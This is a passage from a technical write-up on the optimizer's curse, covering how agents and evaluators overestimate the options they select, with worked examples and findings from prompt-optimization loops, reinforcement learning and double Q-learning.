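| 16 | 1.77 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 20.9 | 15.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 22.7 | 17.7 |

The overestimation grows more slowly as the number of plans rises. Going from one plan to two adds 4 points, and going from 50 to 100 adds less than 2. The agent's choices also improve as it compares more plans, and because the reliability is 0.5, they improve by as much as the overestimation grows. An agent that compared fewer plans to make its forecasts more accurate would choose worse plans.

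The expected curve is a straight line when plotted against m_N instead of N, with an intercept equal to the offset, 5 points, and a slope of 7.07. Investigators can also measure the standard deviation of the estimates within a pool, which is 14.1 points here. Multiplying it by the slope gives V = 100, and subtracting V from the variance of the estimates gives s² = 100. The growth test can be used to recover the offset, the reliability and the total size of the errors that differ between options, but not to divide V into the 36 that comes from repeatable error and the 64 that comes from noise.

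A common approximation for m_N is √(2 ln N), but it is inaccurate for small sets. Hu and Tang point out that it gives 1.67 for four options, where the correct value is 1.03. In the running example, it would predict an overestimation of 16.8 points instead of 12.3.

The value √(2 ln N) is an upper limit on m_N for any N. *QSIM* (2026), which presents a method for training teams of agents, includes the standard proof. For any positive t, the exponential of t times the largest draw is at most the sum of the exponentials of t times each draw, and that sum averages N · e^(t²/2). Since the exponential function is convex, m_N is then at most (ln N)/t + t/2, which is smallest when t = √(2 ln N). For a team, the options are combinations of the members' actions. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the team, so the limit grows with the square root of the team's size. With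 ten actions per agent, the limit is 2.1 standard deviations for one agent and 4.8 for five agents, who have 100,000 combinations.

### How well the curve fits real evaluators

Hu and Tang's experiments show how accurate the normal approximation can be. They used the same model to predict what fraction of the best rewrite's measured lead would remain on held-out questions. Across nine settings and test sets of 8 to 256 questions, the prediction differed from the observed fraction by 0.064 on average. The average error fell to 0.034 when they replaced the normal distribution of true effects with the measured distribution, which included some very bad rewrites.

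They also examined GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites an AI system's instructions and returns the version with the best validation score. Here the overstatement is the gain on the validation questions minus the gain on held-out questions. With 16 validation questions from TREC, a question-classification task, the overstatement was 19.6 points after 1,000 evaluations and 26.5 points after 2,250. The real improvement stayed at about 19 points, so the longer search increased only the overstatement. On a second task, sorting banking queries, the overstatement hardly grew, from 17.6 points to 18.8.

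Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the formula predicted. Hu and Tang note that GEPA also uses the validation scores to decide which versions enter the pool, so selection happens before the final choice as well. For MIPROv2, another optimizer, the formula predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points in one setting, but the actual overstatement was 5.5.

Comparing two GEPA runs can make N seem to matter more than it does. After 2,250 evaluations on TREC, the run with 16 validation questions had collected 91 versions, and the run with 256 questions had collected 9. Their overstatements were 26.5 and −1.9 points. A pool of 91 has an m_N about 1.7 times that of a pool of 9. But scores from 16 questions also have about four times the standard error of scores from 256, so the extra noise probably explains more of the difference than the larger pool does.

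### The number of actions in reinforcement learning

In *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thrun and Schwartz (1993) studied this growth in Q-learning programs that store action values in a neural network or a similar approximation. To update an action's value, such a program adds the immediate reward to γ times the highest estimated value available in the next situation, where γ is a discount factor below 1.

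Suppose that the next situation offers m equally good actions and that the errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −w and w. Thrun and Schwartz proved that the update is then too high by an average of

γw(m − 1)/(m + 1)

The highest of m uniform draws lies on average a fraction m/(m + 1) of the way up their range, so the largest of m errors between −w and w averages w(m − 1)/(m + 1). This is a third of w for two actions, two thirds for five and about 0.9 of w for twenty. It can never exceed w, because no single error can. Normal errors have no upper limit, so with them the overestimation keeps growing slowly as actions are added. How the overestimation grows therefore depends on the distribution of the errors.

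If the actions are not equally good, the formula is an upper bound on the overestimation. The overestimation is zero when the best action is so far ahead that its range of possible estimates doesn't overlap with the second-best action's. Thrun and Schwartz expected the overestimation to come close to the bound in robot navigation, where many movements lead to equally good places, and to stay well below it in games, where few moves are good.

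Repeated updates can turn a small overestimate into a large one, since each inflated value feeds into the next update. Thrun and Schwartz calculated how accurate the approximation must be for a robot that receives a reward of 1 at the end of a 60-step path. Under their worst-case assumptions, learning fails when w exceeds 0.019 with two actions, 0.009 with five and 0.007 with twenty. In one of their simulations, learned values often exceeded the correct ones by 10 or more, although no reward was larger than 1. A curve from a partly trained program therefore reflects its earlier updates as well as the number of actions. Overestimates may also be slow to disappear. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, averaged ten runs of a textbook example and found that positive errors stayed large for longer than negative ones.

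To isolate the effect of the number of actions, van Hasselt and colleagues simulated a single update in which all actions had the same true value and the errors were independent draws from a standard normal distribution. They averaged each result over 100 repetitions. The overestimation rose with the number of actions, as m_N predicts. When they took the chosen action's value from a second, independent set of estimates, the average error was about zero. The next test uses this idea. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) reports the same growth in experiments with increasingly large sets of actions.

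Van Hasselt and colleagues proved a lower bound on the overestimate, √(C/(m − 1)), that falls as the number of actions m increases, which seems to suggest that overestimation shrinks with more options. The bound falls because it describes the errors that cause the least overestimation. If the errors must add up to zero and have an average square of C, the largest positive error is smallest when one action has a large negative error and all the others share an equal, small positive one.

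If the mean squared error C is 100, the smallest possible overestimate with five actions is 5, which occurs when four errors are +5 and the fifth is −20. With 101 actions, it is 1, which occurs when a hundred errors are +1 and the last is −100. Real errors rarely have this pattern. If they are independent and normal with the same variance of 100, the highest error averages 11.6 among five actions and about 25 among 101. Van Hasselt and colleagues call the fall in the lower bound an artifact and say that overestimation typically increases with the number of actions.

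Curves from reinforcement learning need adjusting before they can be compared with the growth test. Researchers in that field usually subtract the true value of the best action from the highest estimate, whereas the growth test subtracts the true value of the chosen action. The two results are the same if all the actions are equally good. Otherwise the first is smaller, because the chosen action is sometimes not the best one. With four options in the running example, the first is 9.3 points and the growth test gives 12.3.

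This difference may also explain the error that Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007. For three options one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate exceeds the best option's true value by about 0.22 on average, the figure they first published. The corrected figure, 0.54, is the average error on the chosen option.

### Growth does not show that the error is noise

An overestimate that grows with N can come from noise or from repeatable error that differs between options. Comparing more options gives more chances for a lucky estimate, but it also gives more chances to pick an option whose repeatable error is large and positive. The formula contains only V, the total variance of d and ε, and the same V can come from either. A common offset cannot explain the growth, because it affects all options equally.

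Two hypothetical evaluators each have an offset of 5 points. One has no repeatable error and noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. The other has no noise but has repeatable errors with the same standard deviation, so it always gives the same plan the same score. Both overestimate the best of four plans by 12.3 points and the best of sixteen by 17.5. Averaging many scores for each plan would stop the first evaluator's overestimation from growing with the number of plans, but would not change the second's.

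The research that established that overestimation grows with the number of options was partly about repeatable error. Thrun and Schwartz described a neural network's errors as noise, but a trained network gives the same value every time it receives the same input. The ten-action example from van Hasselt and colleagues, described earlier, had no randomness.

Overestimation on leaderboards can combine noise and systematic error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) calculates the advantage of submitting K versions of a model and publishing the best as m_K times the standard deviation of what it calls pipeline noise. It mentions 27 versions of Llama 4 that Meta tested privately on Chatbot Arena. If a single language-model judge with fixed settings replaced the voters, the estimated advantage would be 56 rating points, because a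 developer could then exploit the judge's preferences as well as the sample of votes. Those preferences would recur every time the judge scored the models, so part of this "noise" is systematic error.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how large an overestimate can be when the estimates are stable. Some governments use statistical models to decide where to settle refugees. A model predicts each person's chance of finding work in each city, and an algorithm assigns people to cities to maximize predicted employment. Researchers then often use the same kind of prediction to estimate how much employment the algorithm adds.

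Bastani and colleagues built a simulation that resembled the real data, except that no assignment could do better than a random one. The usual method still reported employment gains of around 60%, and the gains remained substantial and stable when the researchers repeated the analysis on resampled data. Published estimates for real refugees range from 22% to 75%. The method can therefore report gains of that size when there are none, although the simulation doesn't show that the published gains are false.

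They explain that a model can be accurate on average for the people in its training data and still be wrong about particular combinations of person and city. The algorithm then picks the combinations the model is too optimistic about. If the model is too simple to fit the real pattern, even unlimited data won't remove these errors. Earlier work on the winner's curse, another name for the optimizer's curse, had mostly assumed random errors. So if the overestimation grows with N, a common offset can't be the only cause, but distinguishing d from ε requires other evidence.

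### What else changes the slope

The slope, V/√(s² + V), depends on how much the options differ in value as well as on the evaluator's errors. If the true values of the plans in the running example had a standard deviation of 20 points instead of 10, and the evaluator's errors stayed the same, it would overestimate the best of sixteen by 12.9 points instead of 17.5. If all the plans were equally good, it would overestimate by 22.7 points. Someone comparing two agents could therefore conclude that one has a better evaluator when its plans only vary more in value.

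Overestimation is greatest when the options are equally good, as in Smith and Winkler's example with three options. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves a similar result for models that compete over a series of test questions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) ran simulations with different numbers of actions. The gap between the highest estimate and the best action's true value followed m_N when the actions were equally good, but collapsed once one action was clearly better.

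Unequal errors have the opposite effect. Arbuzov simulated ten bidders for an object worth the same to all of them. Their estimates were unbiased, but the standard deviation of their errors ranged from 0.2 to 1.1. The most precise bidder won 0.85% of the auctions and the least precise won 20.5%. The winner overpaid by an average of 0.30 when it was the most precise bidder and 1.41 when it was the least precise. Similarly, if a few of an agent's plans are hard to evaluate, the agent will choose those plans more often as N rises. The overestimation then grows faster than m_N, so the line on the plot bends upwards.

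*Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) gives an upper bound on the gap between the highest estimate and the best true value. The bound holds for unbiased estimates, whatever the distribution of their errors. If the N estimates have equal variances, it is √(N − 1) standard deviations, which is 3.9 for sixteen options, compared with 1.77 for independent normal errors. Rare, very large errors can make the overestimation grow much faster with the number of options than normal errors would, which is one reason to test an agent on unfamiliar tasks too.

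When some options are near-duplicates, N is larger than the number of distinct options. Suppose an agent drafts sixteen plans, which are four wordings each of four different plans. If the evaluator gives every wording of a plan the same score, the agent is effectively comparing four options, and it overestimates its choice by 12.3 points instead of 17.5. If each wording's score has separate random noise, extra wordings still increase the overestimation, because choosing the best-rated of four wordings of a single plan selects only on noise. With a noise standard deviation of 8 points, this adds 8.2 points to the overestimation and nothing to the plan's value.

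### A threshold can act like a larger N

Many agents draft plans until one scores above a threshold, then carry out that plan, instead of comparing a fixed number of options. The records may then show only one plan, even though the threshold has selected for positive errors, as in Eliasson and Fosgerau's model.

Hu and Tang calculate the overestimation in a simple case. A proposed change makes a system worse by an amount e, and the measurement of its effect has normal noise with a standard deviation of e. The system accepts the change only if the measured effect is positive. The measurement error averages zero overall, but 1.53e among accepted changes. This is almost the same as the overestimation from choosing the best of ten equally good options, for which m_N is 1.54.

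In the running example, suppose the agent accepts the first plan that scores at least 20 points above the average for its pool. About 8% of plans do, so it drafts 13 on average. It overestimates the accepted plan by 18.2 points, the same as if it had chosen the best of twenty. If the records contain only the accepted plans, investigators who treat each as the only plan drafted (N = 1) would mistake the 18.2 points for the offset, which is actually 5 points.

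Hu and Tang's loops combine a comparison with a threshold, because they adopt the best of four rewrites only if it scores higher than the current version. For rewrites adopted in the first round using 16 questions, a prediction that accounted for both steps gave an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and the actual average was 9.1. Predictions for individual settings were less accurate. In one setting the predicted overstatement was 5.9 points and the actual 1.9, and in another the predicted was 7.0 and the actual 12.9, but each setting had only a handful of adopted rewrites.

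### What a flat curve can hide

If the overestimation stays the same as N rises, picking the highest-scoring plan adds little to it. The evaluator may still be badly wrong. For example, the overestimation doesn't change with N if the evaluator scores every plan exactly 30 points too high, or if it gives every plan the same score.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example of a judge that cannot tell answers apart. Four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, but the judge gives them all the same top score. The agent therefore chooses at random and gets an average quality of 0.74 instead of 0.90. If the shared score is 1.0, the overestimation averages 0.26 whether the agent compares one answer or four. The overestimation doesn't grow with the number of answers, but the agent gains nothing from comparing more of them.

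A curve can also look flat when the errors are large but the differences in true value are much larger. If the true values in the running example had a standard deviation of 50 points, the overestimation would rise by only 3.5 points between one option and sixteen, although the errors that differ between plans would still have a standard deviation of 10. The same evaluator would overestimate its choice by much more in a pool of similar plans, for instance after another program had removed the weak ones. Investigators can detect this case by plotting the true value of the chosen option next to the overestimation. The true value rises by 87 points between one option and sixteen in the varied pool, but it doesn't rise at all with the judge that gives every answer the same score.

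## Does the overestimation disappear when the chosen option is scored again?

If the agent in the first example scores plan B again, the 9 points of lucky noise will on average disappear, but the score will still be 12 points too high. Investigators can find out how much of an agent's overestimation comes from occasion noise by comparing the two scores over many decisions.

A second score removes only the overestimation caused by errors that change between scorings. If the same evaluator scores the option again on the same material, only the occasion noise changes. Using new test questions also removes any advantage the option got from old questions that happened to suit it. A gold label removes all the evaluator's errors, including those it repeats.

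### The expected second score

After the agent chooses an option as usual, the same evaluator scores that option again without seeing the first score, and the investigators subtract the second score from the first. The agent must keep its choice even if the second score is low, because switching would mean selecting on that score too. The investigators can't replace the second score with the average of the two, because the average keeps half of the noise that helped the option get chosen.

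With 16 plans in the running example, the highest estimate is on average 25 points above the pool's average. The estimates have a variance of 200, of which 100 comes from true value, 36 from repeatable error and 64 from noise. Because these parts are independent and normally distributed, each contributes to the winner's lead in proportion to its variance. On average, 12.5 points of the lead are real, 4.5 are repeatable error and 8 are noise. Scoring the winner again removes the 8 points of noise on average, so the overestimation falls from 17.5 points to 9.5, made up of the 5-point offset and the 4.5 points of repeatable error.

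If V_d and V_ε are the variances of the repeatable error and the noise, then in the notation of the growth test

average fall = m_N · V_ε/√(s² + V)

remaining overestimation = b + m_N · V_d/√(s² + V)

| Options compared (N) | Overestimation, first score | Overestimation, second score | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 12.3 | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| 16 | 17.5 | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 22.7 | 11.4 | 11.3 |

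Choosing among 16 plans adds 12.5 points to the overestimation, and scoring the chosen plan again removes 8 of them, or 64%. This share is V_ε/V for any number of plans above one. It doesn't depend on how much the plans differ in value, so it is easier to compare between agents than the slope of the growth curve.

Investigators can measure the fall without gold labels, but they need gold labels to measure how much overestimation remains after it. Multiplying the 8-point fall by the standard deviation of the estimates, 14.1, and dividing by m_N, 1.77, gives a noise variance of 64. The growth test gave a combined variance of 100 for d and ε, which leaves 36 for the repeatable error. With 100 decisions, the fall has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

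Rescoring one randomly drawn plan from each decision also helps. Nobody selected these plans for their scores, so their average should stay about the same. If it moves, the evaluator has changed between the scorings, and the investigators should subtract that change from the drop in the chosen plans' scores.

### Perfect agreement is not accuracy

The noise-free evaluator in the previous section would overestimate the best of sixteen plans by 17.5 points every time it scored that plan. Perfect agreement between repeated scores shows that there is no occasion noise, but it is not evidence that the scores are accurate.

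Two scores can also agree because the software stored the first one and reused it. In Hu and Tang's experiments, each run scored a given set of instructions on a given question once and saved the score, so a request for a second score would have returned the saved one.

Setting a language model's temperature to zero, so that it always takes the most likely next word, does not guarantee identical scores when it is run again. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) had an unchanged copy of the model Qwen3-8B answer 200 mathematics problems twice at this setting. It solved 9 problems only on the first pass and 6 others only on the second. The main cause was the way servers batch requests. In a further comparison, 8% of the verdicts changed when the researchers sent 64 requests at once, compared with 2% when they sent one at a time.

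The amount of this type of noise depends on the task. Across the runs of Hu and Tang's main study, at most 1.5% of the verdicts on the starting instructions differed for two tasks with short answers, but up to 9.8% differed for GSM8K, a set of school math problems that need long answers. Scoring a rewrite again on the same questions would therefore have removed little of its luck on the short-answer tasks, so Hu and Tang needed new questions to remove it.

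### Self-improvement loops on new questions

In each round of their loops, a Qwen model saw its current instructions and four questions it had answered wrongly, then wrote four rewrites. The loop scored the rewrites on a fixed selection set of 16, 64 or 256 questions and adopted the best one if it scored higher than the current version, a rule known as greedy acceptance. Hu and Tang also scored the adopted versions, and in some runs every rewrite, on 600 held-out questions. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and ran each condition eight times, for 20 rounds each.

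| Model and task | Own score minus held-out accuracy, 16 questions | Same, 256 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC (question types) | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 (customer queries) | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

All figures are percentage points, and 1.5B and 7B are model sizes in billions of parameters. The final version's selection score was 13 to 20 points above its held-out accuracy with 16 selection questions, but only 1 to 5 points above it with 256. This reduction was statistically significant in every row except Banking77 (p = 0.058). The larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, but not on the other two tasks.

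The model behind these experiments treats the measured gain of rewrite k as

measured gain = Δ_k + c + η_k

where Δ_k is the true gain, c is the error that all four rewrites share (the counterpart of the common offset b) and η_k is specific to one rewrite. Choosing the best rewrite selects for η but not for c. The two errors together have a variance of v/n, where n is the number of questions and v measures how much a rewrite's gain varies from one question to the next. In Hu and Tang's runs, v was between about 0.03 and 0.2. If v is 0.1, the standard deviation of the error is 7.9 points with 16 questions and 2.0 points with 256. Between 44% and 60% of the variance was specific to a single rewrite.

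Errors of this size matter more when few rewrites are improvements. The first rewrite often improved on the one-sentence starting instructions, but in later rounds only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the version they would have replaced. A loop that accepts any rewrite with a higher score will then adopt many that scored higher by luck.

When the loops began with poor instructions, part of the reported gain was real. Hu and Tang therefore ran them again with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and already competent instructions. With 16 questions, the average reported gain on TREC was 14.8 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points. On Banking77, the reported gain was 11.7 points and the held-out gain was 0.2. With 256 questions, the reported gains were 6.0 points on TREC and 3.6 on Banking77, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0.

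GEPA, the instruction-rewriting program discussed earlier, had the same problem when it started from its own best result. With 16 validation questions, it reported 25-point improvements on both TREC and Banking77, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points. Using 256 questions did not produce better instructions. For the same number of evaluations, GEPA could try about ten times as many programs with the small set, which may have made up for the noisier scores. GEPA's developers measured their published gains on separate test sets, so Hu and Tang's result applies only to the validation scores.

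MIPROv2 tries a fixed list of instructions, so a smaller validation set doesn't let it search more widely. On TREC, its real gain was 11.4 points with 256 validation questions and 5.8 with 16. On Banking77 with 16 questions, it returned instructions that were really 1.6 points worse than the starting ones, although they scored 5 points better on the validation set.

### How luck builds up on reused questions

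Suppose the current instructions have a true accuracy of 60% but happen to get 12 of the 16 selection questions right, or 75%. A rewrite has to get at least 13 right to replace them. If its luck is independent of theirs, a rewrite with a true accuracy of 65% will do so only 13% of the time. When a rewrite succeeds, its score is at least 81%, and the next rewrite has to beat that. If the loop instead scored both versions on new questions, the 65% rewrite would win a little over half the time.

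The error in a measured gain is the new version's luck minus the old version's luck. When these errors are added up over a run, the luck of the versions in between cancels, so the total is the final version's luck minus the starting version's. Hu and Tang tracked this total, in points, across the greedy runs of their main study.

| Selection questions | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
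| 16 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| 64 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The luck grows most in the early rounds. With 16 questions, rewrites that replaced an already selected version overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, whereas the model for new questions predicts 9.7. A possible reason is that a current version with a lucky score is harder for later rewrites to beat, which Hu and Tang call lock-in. This would make the loop more cautious about replacing versions, but it might keep one that is only lucky. Hu and Tang did not isolate this effect from other causes.

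Drawing new questions in every round would prevent the luck from building up, but it might not produce better instructions. In one exploratory comparison on TREC with 64 questions, loops that drew new questions adopted 33 rewrites over three runs and gained 14.4 points, while loops that reused their questions adopted 16 and gained 21.3. Without lock-in, harmful rewrites may have had more chances to be adopted, although three runs of a single setting are weak evidence.

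### Corrections inside the loop

A more careful acceptance rule would require a larger measured gain before the loop adopts a rewrite. Suppose that rewrites change accuracy by μ on average, with a standard deviation of s, and that their measured gains have independent errors with a standard deviation of e. To maximize the expected gain of one decision, the loop should adopt the highest-scoring rewrite only if its measured gain exceeds −μe²/s². A pilot study of the 1.5B model gave μ = −9.4 and s = 7.1 points for later rounds on TREC. If e is 8 points, the threshold is about 12 points, or two questions out of 16, whereas greedy acceptance requires a gain of only one question.

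Hu and Tang tested a rule of this kind that also allows for the shared error c. On isolated decisions with 16 new questions, it outperformed greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision. It adopted a rewrite in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for greedy acceptance. But over whole runs with reused questions, the rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, with a standard error of 1.1.

They also tried re-scoring within the loop, using a rule called select-then-confirm. It picks the best rewrite on half of the selection questions and adopts it only if it also beats the current version on the other half. Over whole runs, it ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance, with a standard error of 1.2. With 16 selection questions, its final versions still scored 10 to 18 points above their held-out accuracy. The confirming half is new only in the first round. In later rounds, the loop has already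 used it to decide which version to keep. Each half also has only eight questions.

Neither average difference from greedy acceptance was statistically significant. Hu and Tang calculated that their combined test of the calibrated rule had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 3.2 points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. A conventional significance test, which also accepted few rewrites, lost 7.4 points of real gain on TREC with the 1.5B model and 12.3 points with the 7B model.

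An audit with new questions measured progress better. After 19 rounds, Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 questions not used in selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 selection questions uses on its rewrites.

| Estimate of the gain (16 selection questions) | Average error | Typical error of one estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's own report | +10.8 | 15.5 |
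| The loop's report after shrinkage | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 64 new questions | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit with 128 new questions | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The 64-question audit removed the average bias, but its typical error (root mean square) was 5.7 points, almost as large as the average true gain of 6.2. The audit can show that progress is overestimated across a set of loops, but not whether a particular loop has gained 3 points. Hu and Tang estimate that this would take a few hundred questions. Shrinkage needed no new questions and almost removed the average error over all runs, but it left average errors between −8.5 and +5.8 points within single settings with greedy acceptance. It corrects for the luck of one rewrite relative to the others in its round, but not for the luck that the current version has accumulated.

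An audit stays unbiased only if nobody uses it to choose. If the engineers run several loops and keep the one with the best audit result, that result is biased because they used the audit questions to select the loop.

### Other audits of self-improving models

In *PACE*, Shawn (2026) checked individual changes instead of final scores. Each round, a separate language model proposed one edit to the instructions of a small Qwen2.5 model, and a greedy loop kept the edit if it raised the score on the same 40 questions. Shawn then scored each adopted edit on 120 new questions and labelled it false if accuracy did not rise. In runs where one edit offered a large, known improvement, 30% to 42% of the adopted edits were false. When no large improvement was available, the loops adopted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them were false.

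An edit that changes nothing counts as false here, so the percentages overstate the harm. The largest model adopted about 13 edits per run, all counted as false, but its accuracy didn't change. The smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points. If an edit changes one answer in ten, an audit with 120 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so some edits counted as false may have been small improvements. Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in their exploratory runs on Banking77, but not in their main study, where the loops lost an average of 0.6 points (standard error 0.7).

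Shawn's alternative to greedy acceptance is a betting test that starts with one unit of money. On each question where the old and new versions differ, the test bets half its money that the new version is right, and it adopts the edit if the money reaches 20 units. If the edit is no better than the current version, the bets are at best fair, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The test adopted only the known improvement. With the largest model, the average gain was 74 points, compared with 54 for greedy acceptance, and it varied much less between runs.

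The 1-in-20 guarantee applies to a single edit tested on new questions. Hu and Tang point out that the guarantee fails if the loop first picks the best of several rewrites or reuses its questions from round to round. The test also needs at least eight more wins than losses, a margin that 16 questions rarely produce.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found smaller effects when the scoring questions were not used in the search. They tuned eleven language models with two search methods, then scored each shortlist of prompts on a separate pool of questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. The winner's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method.

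That difference is not all overestimation. The reference is a weighted average over the whole shortlist, in which a prompt that scores 5 points higher gets only about 5% more weight. A winner that is truly better than the rest of the shortlist would therefore exceed the reference even without overestimation. Zhang and colleagues also report a fairer comparison. They repeatedly chose the winner on part of the pool and scored it on the rest, which lowered its average score by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Some of that drop may have occurred because they had fewer questions to choose with and so picked worse prompts.

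Scoring an unchanged model again can also make it seem to improve. Researchers sometimes credit training with a new ability if a model solves a problem that it failed in every attempt before training. Xu and colleagues applied this rule to two evaluations of the same untrained model, each with 128 attempts per problem. The model never solved 25 of the competition problems in the first evaluation, but it appeared to have learned 7 of them by the second. Picking problems with no successes favours bad luck, just as picking the highest score favours good luck, so the second result tends to be better.

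Requiring two successes would exclude all seven problems, because the model had solved each only once in 128 attempts. But Xu and colleagues had eleven separate evaluations of the untrained model, which gave them 110 comparisons. Across these, 5.8% of the unsolved problems still showed an apparent new ability under the stricter rule. A single repeat can therefore give a misleading estimate of the noise.

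They then pooled the eleven evaluations into a baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem and tested each trained model against it. Training on a stronger model's answers improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times. Three forms of self-training improved results on 0 to 2 of them.

### Double Q-learning

Reinforcement learning can use the same idea during training. In Q-learning, a lucky error affects both which action the program picks and what value it learns. Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates and trains them on different experience. It uses one set to pick the action and the other to supply its value.

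Scoring the chosen option again with a second set of estimates reduces overestimation only to the extent that the two sets make different errors. Double DQN, a common version for neural networks, takes its second set from an older copy of the same network. The copy shares many of the network's errors, so some overestimation remains, as Nagarajan, White and Machado point out in *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025). They trained two sets of estimates on different samples of experience, though the two sets shared part of a network. This reduced the overestimation further, and the program did better than Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games.

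Double Q-learning can underestimate the value of the best action because the second set of estimates scores the action that the first set picked, which may not be the best. *Cross Learning in Deep Q-Networks* (2020) shows that, if the estimates are unbiased and independent, the expected result is an average of the actions' true values, weighted by each action's probability of being picked. This average cannot exceed the highest true value, and it is lower whenever a worse action has some chance of being picked.

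In Smith and Winkler's example of three options with true values one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate averages 0.22 above the best option's value, while a second, independent estimate of the chosen option averages 0.32 below it. The second estimate is still an unbiased estimate of the chosen option's own value. The re-scoring test compares the score with that value, so the shortfall does not affect the test.

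*Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* cites proofs that, for various distributions, no unbiased estimator of the highest true value exists. Splitting the data in two also leaves fewer observations for each set of estimates, so each set is noisier and more likely to rank a worse action highest.

*Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (Wagenbach and Sabatelli, 2022) measured both errors in three small environments. The table gives the estimated value of the starting position minus its correct value.

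| Environment | Correct value | Q-learning | Double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with random rewards | 0.36 | +14.43 | −7.22 |
| Blackjack | −0.045 | +0.008 | −0.080 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | about 181 | +1,459.3 | −131.9 |

The underestimation was smaller than the overestimation on the grid and the cart, but larger in blackjack. Because the program undervalued its options in blackjack, it tended to stop instead of drawing another card, and it won less. On the cart, the two methods performed about equally well, even though Q-learning's estimate was about nine times the correct value.

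Repeated updates can spread underestimates from one situation to another, just as they spread overestimates. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) showed that training may then settle on one of several suboptimal solutions.

Whether overestimation or underestimation does more damage depends on the task. In *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020), Lan, Pan and colleagues gave programs a choice between a guaranteed reward of zero and a situation with eight actions whose rewards varied widely. When those rewards averaged +0.1, Q-learning learned the right choice fastest and double Q-learning settled on the wrong one. When they averaged −0.1, double Q-learning was fastest. Lan and colleagues explain that overestimation encourages a program to explore uncertain actions, which helps only if those actions are good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Weighted Q-Learning*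 (2020) adds that overestimation can be harmless when the actions differ greatly in value, while underestimation works well when their values are similar.

Lan and colleagues' own method lets the designer choose between overestimation and underestimation by setting how many value estimates to keep for each action. It takes the lowest estimate for each action and picks the action whose lowest estimate is highest. They derived the bias for equally good actions whose estimation errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −w and w. With eight actions and no discounting, the chosen action's estimate is on average 0.78w too high with one estimate per action, 0.13w too high with three, and 0.06w too low with four.

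## Are the errors shared across candidate actions or across evaluators?

Errors can be correlated in two ways. One evaluator may make the same error about every option. For example, an agent that expects too much traffic on a web service will overrate every plan for speeding it up. Or several evaluators may make the same error about one option. For example, three language models may all overrate the plan with the longest explanation. Making the same error about every option doesn't change their ranking. An error about one option can change which option ranks first, and averaging the evaluators' scores won't remove the error if they all make it.

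| | Only one evaluator makes the error | All the evaluators make the error |
|---|---|---|
| It affects every option equally | Same ranking; averaging evaluators reduces the error | Same ranking; averaging leaves the error |
| It affects one option | The winner can change; averaging reduces the error | The winner can change; averaging leaves the error |

### Errors shared by all the options

The common offset b affects every option equally, but it can still lead to a bad decision when the agent must choose between acting and not acting. Suppose that in the first example a plan must be worth at least 70 points to justify the engineers' time. Plan B scores 73, so the agent carries it out. Without the 5-point offset, it would score 68 and the agent would correctly leave the service alone, since no plan is worth more than 58.

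To measure the correlation across options, investigators draw several options at random from each decision and subtract each option's gold label from its estimate. They then split the variance of these errors into variance within decisions and variance between decisions. In the running example, the variance within decisions is 100, from repeatable error and noise, and the variance between decisions is 16, from the offset. The correlation between the errors of two plans in the same decision is therefore 16/(16 + 100), or about 0.14.

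The average error in a decision still contains some repeatable error and noise, so investigators have to subtract the variance these add. With four plans per decision, the averages have a variance of 16 + 100/4 = 41, and subtracting a quarter of the within-decision variance, or 25, leaves 16. With 100 such decisions, the estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.05, which is small enough to show that the offset varies but too large to measure precisely how much.

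This correlation does not detect an offset that is the same in every decision. If an evaluator scored every plan 30 points too high, the variance between decisions would be zero. Only the average error, which the unselected-options test measures, would show the 30 points. In the running example, neither the average offset of 5 points nor the variance of 16 can be calculated from the other.

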